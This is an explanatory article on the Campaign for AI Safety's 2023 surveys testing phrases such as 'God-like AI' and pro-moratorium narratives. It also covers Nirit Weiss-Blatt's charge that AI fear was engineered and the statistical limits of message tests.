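# The Campaign for AI Safety's 2023 Surveys on How to Phrase AI Risk

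## The Campaign for AI Safety and why it tested messages

In 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, a small Australian advocacy group, ran a series of surveys to learn which words and arguments about dangerous artificial intelligence worried people most, and which won the most support for an AI moratorium. A moratorium would halt the development of more capable AI systems, by agreement or by law. The group's founder, Nik Samoylov, is a market researcher, and he planned to turn the results into a handbook for other campaigners. The surveys are probably remembered today mainly because Nirit Weiss-Blatt cited them as evidence that campaigners deliberately manufacture fear of AI. Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, named after her term for what she regards as exaggerated public fear of AI. According to the summary of her view in Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns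 are targeting to influence public policy*, groups of this kind test narratives and target their messages to push the fringe idea that AI might exterminate humanity into the mainstream.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and over the following months the prospect of AI wiping out humanity, previously a topic for specialist forums, began to be discussed in newspapers and parliaments. Two open letters helped bring it to wider attention. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first in March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio (2023), a leading computer scientist in Montreal, who announced it on his website.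 Many people who worked on AI policy strongly disliked the letter, and the dispute grew into something like a split between those who worried about the harms AI was already doing and those who worried about what a much more powerful AI might do later.

The second letter, a single sentence, came in May from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit unconnected to Samoylov's Campaign despite the similar name. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported that day that they included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety also lists Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a sitting US congressman. The letter didn't demand a pause, which must be part of why the heads of the laboratories could sign it. It was useful publicity for the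 Campaign, but fell far short of the group's goal of getting those laboratories to stop. Both letters concerned existential risk, or x-risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of some permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

In April 2023, between the two letters, Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times on the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hogarth, an investor in AI startups and co-author of the annual State of AI Report, thought "AGI" was too tame a term and preferred "God-like AI", a phrase the Campaign later tested twice. ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) quotes his definition of it as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. His requests were fairly moderate. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like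 AI* (2023) lists more money for alignment research (work on keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions), cooperation between companies instead of competition, and openness to some government oversight.

Hodan Omaar, who wrote the statement from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, complained that the label "God-like" frames the issue "in a deliberately polarizing way". In her view, it plays down the benefits such a system might bring and implies that fallible scientists are reaching for powers fit only for a deity. She compared it with earlier fears that physicists at CERN were playing God with their particle accelerator. Samoylov wanted to know whether the phrase put ordinary people off, and his first test suggested that it did, especially among older people.

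Weiss-Blatt describes the same main events of these months, but with the opposite sympathies. In Techdirt's *2024*, she names both open letters among the key moments of the panic and writes that the x-risk movement shattered the Overton window (the range of opinions considered respectable in public debate) rather than shifting it.

### A market researcher takes up the cause

Around the beginning of April 2023, Samoylov posted an appeal titled *Campaign for AI Safety: Please join me* on LessWrong, a forum where people had been arguing about AI risk for well over a decade. In the comments he admitted that until a couple of weeks earlier he had thought AGI was nonsense. He now broadly agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that an AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. Reporters at a White House briefing had just laughed at a question about Yudkowsky's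 argument, and Samoylov took the laughter as a sign of how far public debate had to go. He thought the public lacked an understanding of the danger. "So far, it's just me and my wife," he wrote, and he asked for help from anyone who knew advertising, public relations, law, accounting or how to make a website.

Samoylov knew surveys. He had taken a first-class degree in marketing at the Australian National University and then worked as a consultant at Bain, according to Impact Pricing (2019), a podcast that interviewed him. Daily Research News Online's *Aus Start-Up Automates Conjoint and Discrete Choice* (2017) reported the launch of his company, then spelled Conjoint.ly, with Ujwal Kayande of Melbourne Business School as co-founder. Conjointly says it began in 2016, names Samoylov as its founder and describes product and pricing research as its strongest expertise. His connection to the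 Campaign was public in 2023, when Startup Daily described the Campaign as a lobby group created by the Queensland founder of Conjointly.

Conjointly takes its name from conjoint analysis. In a typical survey, a respondent picks one of three phone plans that differ in price, data allowance and contract length, then picks again from three plans with different combinations of those features. After enough picks from enough people, an analyst can estimate how much each feature adds to a plan's appeal without asking people to explain their preferences, which they do badly. Petrat, in *Case Study*, describes the purpose as understanding the trade-offs that buyers make between options. Survey researchers call any question that asks people to pick or rank several options a choice task, and the options need not be products. Conjointly also sells claims testing, in which the options are sentences about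 a product, and the 2019 podcast advertised a discussion of how conjoint analysis can select claims for consumer goods. Slogans about AI can be tested in much the same way.

Samoylov told LessWrong commenters that he did not expect anyone to solve alignment soon, that the best course was to shut down progress on new capabilities indefinitely, and that this would take the force of law. With a few volunteers, the group then wrote a list of demands, mainly for Australian and American policy-makers, under the milder title "Strong and appropriate regulation of advanced AI to protect humanity". *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023), a press release from the polling company Roy Morgan, describes the Campaign as an association of concerned people who encourage regulation against biosecurity risks, autonomous weapons, uncontrollable AI and human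 extinction. That description does not use the word "moratorium". But Samoylov, whom the release calls the group's coordinator, also used the release to ask for a ban on developing dangerous AI, and the group's newsletters openly called for a moratorium, so the milder wording looks more like tact than concealment.

### Two thousand dollars and a radio advertisement

That spring, a supporter reposted one of the group's early newsletters on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In it, Samoylov wrote that the Campaign for AI Safety had $2,073.24 in its account and spent more than that every week, so someone, presumably Samoylov himself, was covering the difference. More than 160 people had joined "AGI Moratorium HQ", a new Slack workspace (a set of online chat rooms). A trial radio advertisement was running on two stations in Cairns, a city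 in the far north of Queensland, and Samoylov had already noticed that the script needed to mention AI in several places because some listeners tune in halfway through. He linked to the results of a survey about billboards. He was focusing that month on message testing, which he hoped to turn into a handbook on how to communicate existential risk from AI and how to call for a moratorium. He invited readers to send in their own narratives, which he would put into the surveys.

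Message testing means showing alternative wordings or arguments to a sample of the intended audience and measuring which one best produces a chosen reaction. Advertisers do it before they buy airtime, and health agencies do it with cigarette warnings and vaccination reminders. Political campaigns do it constantly, often with dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a speech or advertisement to show which sentences please or annoy them. The research firm Engagious has since used dial tests for messages about AI risk. In July and August 2026, it tested them on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and published the results as *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

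The result of a message test depends on which reaction the tester measures. Kyriacos (2023), in *Who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?*, a question posted on the EA Forum that April, lists five options: whether people remember a message and who sent it, whether it gets them to act, whether it improves their feelings about the subject, whether it catches their attention, and what it brings to mind. A message can easily do well on one measure and badly on another. People may notice a billboard without being convinced by it, or find a phrase both frightening and silly. The Campaign ran into this problem in late May, when it returned to "God-like AI" and scored rival phrases on both how much concern they caused and how readily people agreed with them.

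None of the five is a measure of truth. A message test shows which of several sentences moves an audience, and it works equally well whether they are true or false, so it can look like either courtesy to the audience or manipulation of it. The campaigner may also dislike the result. When Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI, existential risk was the weakest theme.

### What the first readers thought

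Many people on the forums where Samoylov looked for recruits shared his fears but wanted him to slow down. Under the founding appeal, one commenter warned him of the "unilateralist's curse": when many people could each take a step alone, the one who most overrates it is the most likely to act, so the step gets taken even if nearly everyone else thinks it harmful. Others told him to consult people in AI governance before running anything large. One expected ordinary campaigning to "activate unintelligent parts of people's fact evaluation", but also wanted more careful thought about how to explain the issue to outsiders. Other readers encouraged him, including one who thought an organisation with a global moratorium as its only goal was needed now.

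The newsletter revived the argument, mostly because the supporter had added a remark at the top saying that the question of whether anyone should be doing mass outreach on AI safety "is over". The Campaign for AI Safety repost drew two replies on LessWrong, and both rejected this as bad reasoning. One pointed out that people can stop something they have started, and that even if they couldn't, it would still be worth knowing whether starting had been a mistake. On the EA Forum, one reader found the remark hostile and saw a decent chance that outreach would accidentally do significant harm to later efforts, because policy and advocacy are complicated. Another replied that analysis paralysis could be lethal, and that a high chance of survival, which the commenter put at 90%, required a pause within a few months.

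The worried reader on the EA Forum had talked to Samoylov, though, and thought some of his work was great, and was "especially excited about narrative testing". Someone who fears that a clumsy message will discredit the cause has good reason to want it tested on a few hundred people before a whole country hears it. Weiss-Blatt saw the same activity as the planning stage of an "influence operation", as she called it by the end of the year in Techdirt's *2023*.

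### Petitions, a treaty competition and an unclear end

The group did many kinds of work during the rest of 2023. In its late May update, the Campaign for AI Safety announced new billboards in San Francisco and a competition for students to draft a treaty on a moratorium, judged by lawyers and legal scholars. By June it was offering readers factsheets on the problem of controlling AI, a list of court cases against AI companies, and news of protests by PauseAI, a movement that had started demonstrating in the same months. The group also answered government consultations in Britain, Australia and Canada.

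The group's petitions drew few signatures. Samoylov had petitioned the Australian parliament, and in late June *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (Samoylov, 2023) described the petition as gaining momentum with 53 signatures. It reached the House of Representatives on 31 July and then went to the minister for industry and science, who had 90 days to reply. A British petition for a global moratorium, which the group promoted, had 38 signatures at about that time. The group also had little money, closing its financial year on 30 June with 37.33 Australian dollars in the bank (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). It probably could not have caused much public panic with that sum, although its founder owned a survey business and could presumably get research done more cheaply than most activists.

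An ordinary opinion poll got the group into the news. In August the Campaign for AI Safety commissioned Roy Morgan to survey 1,481 Australians by text message. 57% said that AI creates more problems than it solves, and 20% believed that it presents a risk of human extinction within two decades. Unlike a message test, such a poll is meant to keep the wording from influencing the answer, so Roy Morgan took the standard precaution of giving half the sample the statement that AI creates more problems than it solves and the other half the reverse. Several Australian trade publications covered the result, and Sky News mentioned it.

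In September the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) complained that none of the laws then under discussion would prevent or even delay superintelligent AI, and asked supporters to pay for advertisements in London before the British government's AI safety summit in November. It is unclear what happened to the group after that, or whether it ever formally closed. Samoylov's company carried on, and in July 2026 Daily Research News Online's *Conjointly Adds Self-Serve Expert Sampling Option* (2026) reported a new product from its Sydney office. Roy Morgan asked its questions again for *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). The lobbying in Canberra has continued under another name. PauseAI (2026) lists emails from its Australian branch advising every Liberal member of parliament and senator on existential risk as part of its work for the spring of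 2026.

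## What the 2023 surveys asked and found

In the spring of 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety tested names for very powerful AI, longer narratives in favour of a moratorium, and billboards. In August it paid for the Roy Morgan poll. Anyone can look up the poll's sample and questions, but the message tests' sample sizes, countries, exact questions and scores are now hard to find. Only a few sentences about them in newsletters are easy to find. From these we can tell roughly what Samoylov was trying to measure, and rule out some of the conclusions that people might draw.

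### Names for very powerful AI

"God-like AI" did badly in its first test. Around the end of May, the Campaign for AI Safety tested it again alongside phrases with similar meanings, scoring each for agreeableness and concern. The group reported that none of the alternatives did better than "God-like AI" on both measures.

This doesn't necessarily mean that "godlike AI" scored highest on either measure. Suppose (these scores are invented) that "godlike AI" gets 50 for agreeableness and 60 for concern, "uncontrollable AI" gets 45 and 70, and "advanced AI" gets 70 and 30. Neither rival beats "godlike AI" on both measures, yet "godlike AI" comes second on each. A campaigner would choose "uncontrollable AI" if the main aim was to alarm people, or "advanced AI" if it was to get them to agree.

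Luck also produces this kind of result quite often. If ten equally good phrases had scores that were independent random noise, an average of about three would be unbeaten, meaning that no other phrase beats them on both measures. When the phrases are ranked from most to least agreeable, a phrase is unbeaten if it causes more concern than every phrase ranked above it. The chance of that is 1 for the first phrase, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on down to 1/10, and these chances add up to about 2.9. The number is probably higher for real phrases, since alarming phrases are presumably less agreeable, and more phrases are unbeaten when high scores on one measure tend to go with low scores on the other.

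The comparison also covered only phrases close in meaning, and it is unclear whether "uncontrollable AI" was one of them. Roy Morgan's press release lists uncontrollable AI among the dangers that the group wanted governments to regulate, but the phrase is not a close synonym for "godlike AI", because a system could escape its makers' control without being especially powerful.

The two results are compatible, because people can be lukewarm about a phrase and still like its near-synonyms no better. In that case, they may object to the idea rather than the word. Someone who finds it absurd that a computer could acquire the powers of a god probably won't like "superhuman AI" either.

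The phrase seems to have been good at attracting attention, which neither result measures. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a paper critical of alarm about AI, cites Hogarth's report that his essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it appeared. However, Financial Times readers aren't representative of the public, and the essay had more to offer than two words in its title. The paper also puts quasi-religious fear of "godlike powers" at the top of a list of signs that a piece of writing belongs to the panic. The phrase may therefore count against a campaigner with hostile commentators, an effect that a survey of the general public wouldn't measure.

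### Narratives for a moratorium

The Campaign for AI Safety announced the narrative tests in a newsletter, which gave their aim as finding narratives that could convince people of the need for a moratorium. Ben's Bites, summarising Weiss-Blatt, describes the aim of the Campaign and similar groups as finding which narratives best convince people that AI will cause human extinction. One narrative could easily do best at winning support for a moratorium and another at persuading people that extinction is coming. Plenty of people might want a moratorium because they fear for their jobs or distrust the companies, while thinking that talk of extinction is nonsense. Others might come to believe that AI could kill everyone and conclude that their own country should build it before someone less careful does.

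Samoylov's own description is probably the better guide to what he meant to measure, since he wrote it while preparing the surveys. But he also wanted his handbook to cover how to communicate existential risk, so he may well have asked about both. The missing results include which narrative, if any, clearly won.

He invited newsletter readers to contribute narratives, and most of those readers presumably already thought AI was an emergency. This was an easy way to collect arguments, but the test could rank only the ones submitted, and these readers might never have thought of an argument that would have persuaded a sceptic.

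Narratives are also harder to learn from than names, because they differ from one another in many ways at once. If a 200-word story about a man who loses his job to AI beats a 100-word warning from a scientist, the reason could be the job loss, the story form, the extra length or the absence of the scientist. To find out, a tester has to change one feature at a time, which takes many more versions and respondents. A campaigner who only wants to know which text to print can skip this work, but then can't say much about why the text worked, which a handbook is supposed to explain.

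To learn whether a narrative persuades anyone, a tester also needs a comparison group that reads nothing about AI. If 60% of the people who read the best narrative support a moratorium, and so do 58% of the people who read nothing (again, invented figures), the best narrative changed very few minds, however far ahead of the other narratives it finished. Asking the same people before and after they read is cheaper, but some of them will guess what the survey is for and shift their answers to be helpful. Even a well-designed test usually measures opinion a minute or two after reading, while the argument is still fresh.

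### Billboards

The billboard test came before the narrative test. The newsletter that invited people to submit narratives already linked to the billboard results, and by late May the group had new billboards up in San Francisco. In October, before the British government's AI summit, the Campaign for AI Safety was running what it called a small-scale billboard campaign in London to ask for a pause on AI scaling (the training of ever larger models). It is unclear what measure the group used to compare the designs, or whether the design that tested best was used in either city.

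A survey can help find the billboard design that people understand or believe once they are looking, but it is a poor test of whether they would look at all. Respondents look at the picture because they are asked to, while drivers have only a few seconds and must watch the road. Similarly, a survey that played Samoylov's Cairns radio advertisement from the beginning would not have shown him the problem of listeners tuning in halfway through.

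### Ranking phrases and measuring worry

What a test can show depends heavily on its design. In a hypothetical survey, 1,000 people see a list of phrases and each picks the one they find most alarming. "Uncontrollable AI" gets 35% of the picks and "advanced AI" gets 10%. This kind of test, called a choice task, is very good at ranking phrases. The gap is 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 29 (if the survey were repeated many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap). There is therefore practically no chance that "advanced AI" is really more alarming than "uncontrollable AI".

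The result doesn't measure how worried anyone is. The 350 people who picked "uncontrollable AI" may be very worried about it, or they may find every phrase on the list a bit silly and have picked one only because the survey required an answer.

The percentages also depend on what else is on the list. If the tester adds "out-of-control AI", many of the people who pick it will be people who would otherwise have picked "uncontrollable AI", and the two phrases might end up with 17% and 18%. A phrase that had been second with 20% would then come first, even though no one's level of alarm had changed.

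Now suppose that another 1,000 people each see only one phrase, chosen at random. Of the 500 who read "uncontrollable AI", 62% say they are concerned about it, compared with 58% of the 500 who read "advanced AI". This is a randomised wording experiment. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from random differences, so the tester can attribute any gap too large to be luck to the wording. Here the gap is 4 points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by luck from one sample to the next, is √(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.58 × 0.42/500), or about 3.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2 to +10 points.

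The true effect of the wording could therefore be zero or as much as 10 points, a gain that would be valuable to a campaign, so these results don't show that the wording makes no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points, the tester would need about 2,350 people for each phrase, or 4,700 for these two. That is a large sample for a group with about $2,000 in its account, even one whose founder owns a survey company.

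Both invented results could be true of the same public. People who see the phrases side by side notice that "uncontrollable" is the scarier adjective, because the tester asked them to compare adjectives. People who see only one phrase answer mostly from what they already think about AI. In the example, 58% are concerned even with the bland adjective "advanced", so most of the concern doesn't depend on the scarier word.

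The Campaign's scores for agreeableness and concern could have come from either design, or from a survey in which everyone rated every phrase on a scale. Ratings do record how concerned people are, but someone who rates ten phrases in a row is still comparing them, which tends to exaggerate the differences. Samoylov's company sold tests of product claims, so a choice task would have been an obvious tool for him, though this is a guess. If he did use one, a high concern score means only that people found a phrase more alarming than the others on the list. It wouldn't show that people who read about "godlike AI" in a newspaper come away more worried than people who read about "advanced AI".

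The Roy Morgan poll, unlike a choice task, measured how common an opinion was. With 1,481 respondents, the margin of sampling error is about 2.5 points either way for the 57% who said that AI creates more problems than it solves, and about 2 points for the 20% who expected a risk of extinction within two decades. Those margins exclude any error from weighting or from some kinds of people being more willing than others to answer a text message.

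Roy Morgan used two versions of the statement about AI's problems because some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts in front of them, and combining the two halves of the sample cancels out much of that tendency. Comparing the halves instead would test the effect of wording, but with about 740 people in each, one could be fairly confident of an effect only if the gap was larger than about 5 points.

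### Republicans, Democrats and older people

According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, "dangerous AI" resonates more with Republicans, while "superintelligent AI" works better for Democrats. This is the most striking result attributed to these surveys, but the newsletter gives no figures. It is also unclear whose result this is, because the newsletter has just mentioned both the Campaign and the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that also tested messages. The account is second-hand, a short summary of two long articles by Weiss-Blatt. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues date the second article to 15 October 2023, about two weeks before the British summit. If the finding is the Campaign's, the Australian group must have surveyed Americans at least once.

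"Resonates more with Republicans" could mean that a phrase has a bigger lead among Republicans than among Democrats, or that it leads only among Republicans. Suppose that "dangerous AI" concerns 60% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, and "superintelligent AI" concerns 50% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats (invented figures once more). "Dangerous AI" leads by 10 points among Republicans and 2 points among Democrats, so someone could fairly say that it works especially well on Republicans. But a campaigner with these numbers would have no reason to say "superintelligent AI" to either party. Tailoring the phrase to the party makes sense only if the order of the phrases reverses between the parties. Ben's Bites seems to mean a reversal, but there is no way to tell without the numbers.

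Subgroup results are also much less certain than results for a whole sample. If 150 Republicans and 150 Democrats had read each phrase in a randomised experiment, the gap between the two phrases within one party would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Testing whether the parties differ means comparing their gaps, and the difference between the gaps would have a margin of error of about 16 points. In the invented example that difference is 8 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

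Making many comparisons also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Ben's Bites reports that the groups tailored their messages by age, gender and politics. Testing ten phrases across those three divisions would take thirty comparisons. Even if old and young, men and women, and Republicans and Democrats all reacted identically, the usual 5% standard for significance would produce one or two false differences on average, and the chance of at least one would be nearly 80% if the comparisons were independent. Market researchers know this problem well, and Samoylov may have corrected for it, but readers can't tell if they hear only about the differences that somebody found interesting.

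The finding that older people disliked "God-like AI" is better sourced, because the group reported it directly. It is also believable, since older people are on average more religious and might object to comparing AI to God. The same result in the second test would strengthen the finding, but it is unclear whether that happened.

Even if the party difference was real, the Campaign would have had difficulty using it. A group can vary its wording by party in letters, online advertisements or meetings with politicians, but the Campaign was putting much of its effort into a radio advertisement and billboards, and people from both parties saw the same billboards in San Francisco.

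## The charge that fear of AI was engineered, and the replies

In the autumn of 2023, Weiss-Blatt published "The AI Panic Campaign", a two-part article in her newsletter. She presented message testing as the first step in a plan to frighten governments into restricting AI. The article appeared shortly before ministers and AI executives met at Bletchley Park for the British government's AI Safety Summit.

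According to Ben's Bites' summary of the articles, groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory followed their surveys by exaggerating the threat in the media, then sent governments policy proposals, such as a ban on training AI systems with more than a certain amount of computing power, and next targeted the summit. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the groups were manipulating public opinion to get severe laws, including surveillance of AI research and criminal penalties for it. Ben's Bites warned that this was her point of view and that its own biases might have affected the summary. It found the influence of such small groups on policy concerning, "if true".

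Much of this charge is right about what the Campaign did. In the newsletter with the second "godlike AI" result, the Campaign also announced that it had just answered a request for information from Britain's competition regulator, which was looking into foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models). It later made a submission to a South Australian parliamentary committee. So the same few people were testing phrases while lobbying governments. But they were mostly writing to official inquiries, and they asked their readers whether anyone knew of more, which isn't what one expects from a well-connected lobby.

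The charge fits the Existential Risk Observatory less well. *AI x risk in the news how effective are recent media items* describes how the Observatory's researchers asked people to rate their concern about existential risk from AI, from 0 to 10, before and after seeing a news item. The Observatory was measuring the effect of existing coverage, though it could have used the results to decide what to say next.

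Samoylov doesn't seem to have replied to Weiss-Blatt in public. The Campaign for AI Safety's late-October update, sent after both articles had appeared, opened with PauseAI's protests around the world and then covered the London billboards.

### Who cites the surveys

Weiss-Blatt was writing about an AI panic before the Campaign had any surveys. In April 2023, only a couple of weeks after Samoylov started recruiting, she blamed the mass media for making "AI doomerism" mainstream in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. The surveys later gave her evidence of deliberate planning, which bad headlines alone could not provide.

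She soon stopped relying on them. Her December 2023 article for Techdirt mentions neither Samoylov nor the surveys. Its main evidence is that effective altruist organisations, above all the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI. A year later, also in Techdirt, she put the figure at 1.6 billion dollars, partly because she now included a cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute had converted into 665 million dollars.

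Weiss-Blatt repeated the survey argument in April 2024, without naming Samoylov, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. She writes that AI safety organisations "constantly examine" how to target messages about extinction and a moratorium by party, age, gender, education, field of work and place of residence. That claim is sweeping if it rests on two small groups. She also quotes her own conclusion from the second part of "The AI Panic Campaign", that extreme framing "is intended to motivate policymakers to adopt stringent rules". In their paper a month later, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley make the milder claim that such framing *can* motivate policymakers, which could be true even if nobody intended that effect.

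Other people discussed the general charge rather than the surveys. The podcaster Andrew Keen introduced an interview with Weiss-Blatt by describing a "supposedly orchestrated" campaign driven by people like Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Keen wasn't sure how far to trust the theory, but admitted that it "isn't entirely absurd".

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng makes a similar charge about a different study. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. His example is a large study by a British group, which he says he learned about from Weiss-Blatt's newsletter. He doesn't mention Samoylov. He says he respects the honesty of people who fear extinction from AI, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he worries about campaigners who find that warnings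 of extinction don't persuade people and switch to warfare, the environment, jobs or children.

In a 2026 post listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory entry for her newsletter, Weiss-Blatt writes that years of extinction narratives didn't resonate with the public. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that message testing had pushed the fear of extinction into the mainstream, unless "mainstream" means newspapers and ministers rather than ordinary people.

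Another, older argument is that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them look powerful. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* suggests that chief executives probably had no secret plan, but saw that the narrative worked and pushed ahead with it. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, who thinks the warnings draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. This argument doesn't apply to Samoylov, who had no AI product to sell and wanted the companies to stop.

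### Five claims in one

The charge against the campaigners combines several claims that need different evidence:

- They looked for the most alarming words.
- They fitted their words to particular audiences.
- Those words spread widely.
- The words made the public afraid.
- The campaigners didn't believe in the danger, or the danger isn't real.

Finding out whether the words spread and whether they frightened anyone requires polls and experiments. Readers can check the other claims mainly against the writings of the campaigners and their critics.

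### Looking for alarming words

The Campaign did want alarming words, and when it looked for alternatives to "God-like AI", it preferred terms that raised more concern. But it also measured agreeableness, which a group that cared only about alarm would have had no reason to do.

Other advocates also count concern as success. In his own pilot study, Wilson gave people a three-minute explainer on superintelligence and asked whether it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks and more supportive of federal regulation. He hoped to influence public sentiment "strategically" and to make the debate better informed. It seems fair to say that campaigners looked for words that would persuade people to worry, but "the most alarming words" is an exaggeration.

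Samoylov had announced the narrative tests and their purpose openly in a forum post, *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*. People usually call something an influence operation when its organisers conceal who they are or what they want, and he had published both. Drivers who hadn't read the post couldn't have known whether a survey had picked the slogan on a San Francisco billboard, but the same is true of most billboards.

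### Fitting words to audiences

There is good evidence that campaigners looked for differences between audiences, since the Campaign itself reported that older people disliked "God-like AI". There is much less evidence that they then told different people different things. Weiss-Blatt said in 2024 that organisations *examine how to target* their messages, which is a weaker claim than the statement in Ben's Bites that they tailor them. Survey companies routinely record age, gender and education, if only to check that a sample resembles the population. Breaking the results down by group therefore takes almost no extra work and needn't mean that anyone planned separate campaigns. When Engagious tested messages on liberals and conservatives separately in 2026, its main finding was a single narrative that worked with both.

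A doctor who explains an operation differently to a child and to the child's parents isn't deceiving either of them. Adapting words to the listener becomes deceptive when the different words stand for different things. "Dangerous AI" might include a face-recognition system that gets innocent people arrested, while "superintelligent AI" would not. If a campaigner asked Republicans to support a halt to dangerous AI and Democrats to support a halt to superintelligent AI, then told Congress that both parties wanted the same moratorium, Congress would get a false picture even if every respondent had answered honestly. There is no sign that the Campaign did this, but the possibility is the main reason to be wary of choosing wording by party.

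### Whether the campaigners believed it

The accusation that campaigners don't believe their own warnings is far more serious, and it isn't clear that Weiss-Blatt made it in 2023. Her complaint, as Ben's Bites reports it, was that they inflated the threat, which sincere people often do. She came closer in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a review of a documentary. There she quotes with approval the newsletter writer David William Silva, who says the people behind the "AI anxiety machine" know they lack evidence and calls their fear for their own children "nothing but performance". Silva was writing about the doomsayers in the film, not about Samoylov.

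Most of Weiss-Blatt's own evidence counts against the charge that the fear was engineered. In her April 2024 article for Techdirt, she quotes years of forum posts in which leading effective altruists told each other that existential risk was what really mattered, but that they should talk to the public about causes such as malaria nets instead. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports AI safety charities, wrote in 2015 that they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". People faking a fear would have expressed it in public and dropped it in private, but these people played it down in public and discussed it among themselves. The posts are good evidence that the movement managed its image, and even better evidence that its leaders believed in the danger.

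Her warnings about radicalisation also assume that the movement's members are sincere. In Techdirt she compares the movement to a doomsday cult whose members struggle with the stress of believing that the end is near. People who were only pretending to believe this would be unlikely to feel that stress. The forum posts came from the movement's leaders, which weakens the possible reply that the leaders are pretending and only their followers believe.

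The money matters somewhat more. People who earn a living from worrying about AI will probably be slow to stop worrying, so it is reasonable to discount their judgment a little. But this is bias rather than lying, and it hardly applies to Samoylov, whose group was spending more each week than it had in its account. A commenter on the December 2023 Techdirt article made the related point that the central "doomers" had been voicing the same concerns for more than a decade, long before they had much of an audience.

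The Future of Life Institute's pause letter is the best example of people publicly backing a warning they didn't agree with. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite interviews with early signatories, most of whom didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. One of them, Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line. They had other worries about AI, but anyone who read only the list of names would have misjudged their views. This is a fair criticism of open letters, but it is little evidence that people who test slogans are insincere, because someone who believes that AI may kill everyone has as much reason as someone insincere to find out which warnings people listen to.

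### Whether the danger is real

We can't tell whether AI is dangerous from how campaigners choose their words. Ng's own comparison illustrates this. He writes that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, and that millions of people died early from air pollution because countries built too few reactors. If that fear was overblown, we know it from nuclear power's safety record, and the oil companies' motives are only a reason to check that record.

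Weiss-Blatt has also made more direct arguments. Her review of 2024 for Techdirt lists groups that wanted to ban or restrict models trained with more than 10^23 or 10^25 arithmetic operations. She finds these proposals ridiculous because companies had already passed both thresholds without catastrophe. This counts against anyone who forecast disaster at those levels, as the original website of the protest group Stop AI apparently did for any model above 10^23 operations, according to Weiss-Blatt's 2025 reporting. But limits are usually precautions. A government that sets a speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour isn't predicting that everyone who drives at 120 will crash. Examining the case for existential risk itself is a more promising approach, and one of her recent posts, also listed by Reletter, discusses a review of the assumptions behind 81 papers on the subject.

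### Sincere but misleading

The critics' better argument is that a campaigner who picks words for their effect can mislead people about a danger even if he sincerely believes in it.

Suppose a campaigner thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction (the figures here are invented), and writes several slogans that he could honestly defend. Readers take "AI could be very dangerous" to mean a chance of about 2%, "AI could end humanity" to mean 15%, and "AI threatens to end humanity" to mean 40%. If he tests which slogan raises the most concern, the last will probably win, and his audience will think the risk is four times as large as he does. Testing more slogans makes this worse, because a longer list is more likely to include one that greatly overstates his view of the risk.

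The same process tends to remove inconvenient facts. A moratorium might delay new medicines, and a narrative that includes this risk will probably win less support than one that omits it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list the neglect of trade-offs among the signs of a technopanic. Using surveys to choose the messages that win the most support for a moratorium will favor messages that neglect trade-offs, whether or not anyone intends it.

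The campaigner can reply that a warning nobody notices is useless, and that many people may start out with too low an estimate of the risk. If an alarming slogan raises someone's estimate from 1% to 8%, it has brought it closer to the campaigner's own 10%, so alarm isn't a problem in itself. To avoid exaggerating the risk, he could ask readers what they think he is claiming and drop any slogan that they take to mean much more than 10%. The Campaign's scores for concern and agreeableness wouldn't have identified these slogans, because people can readily agree with an exaggeration.

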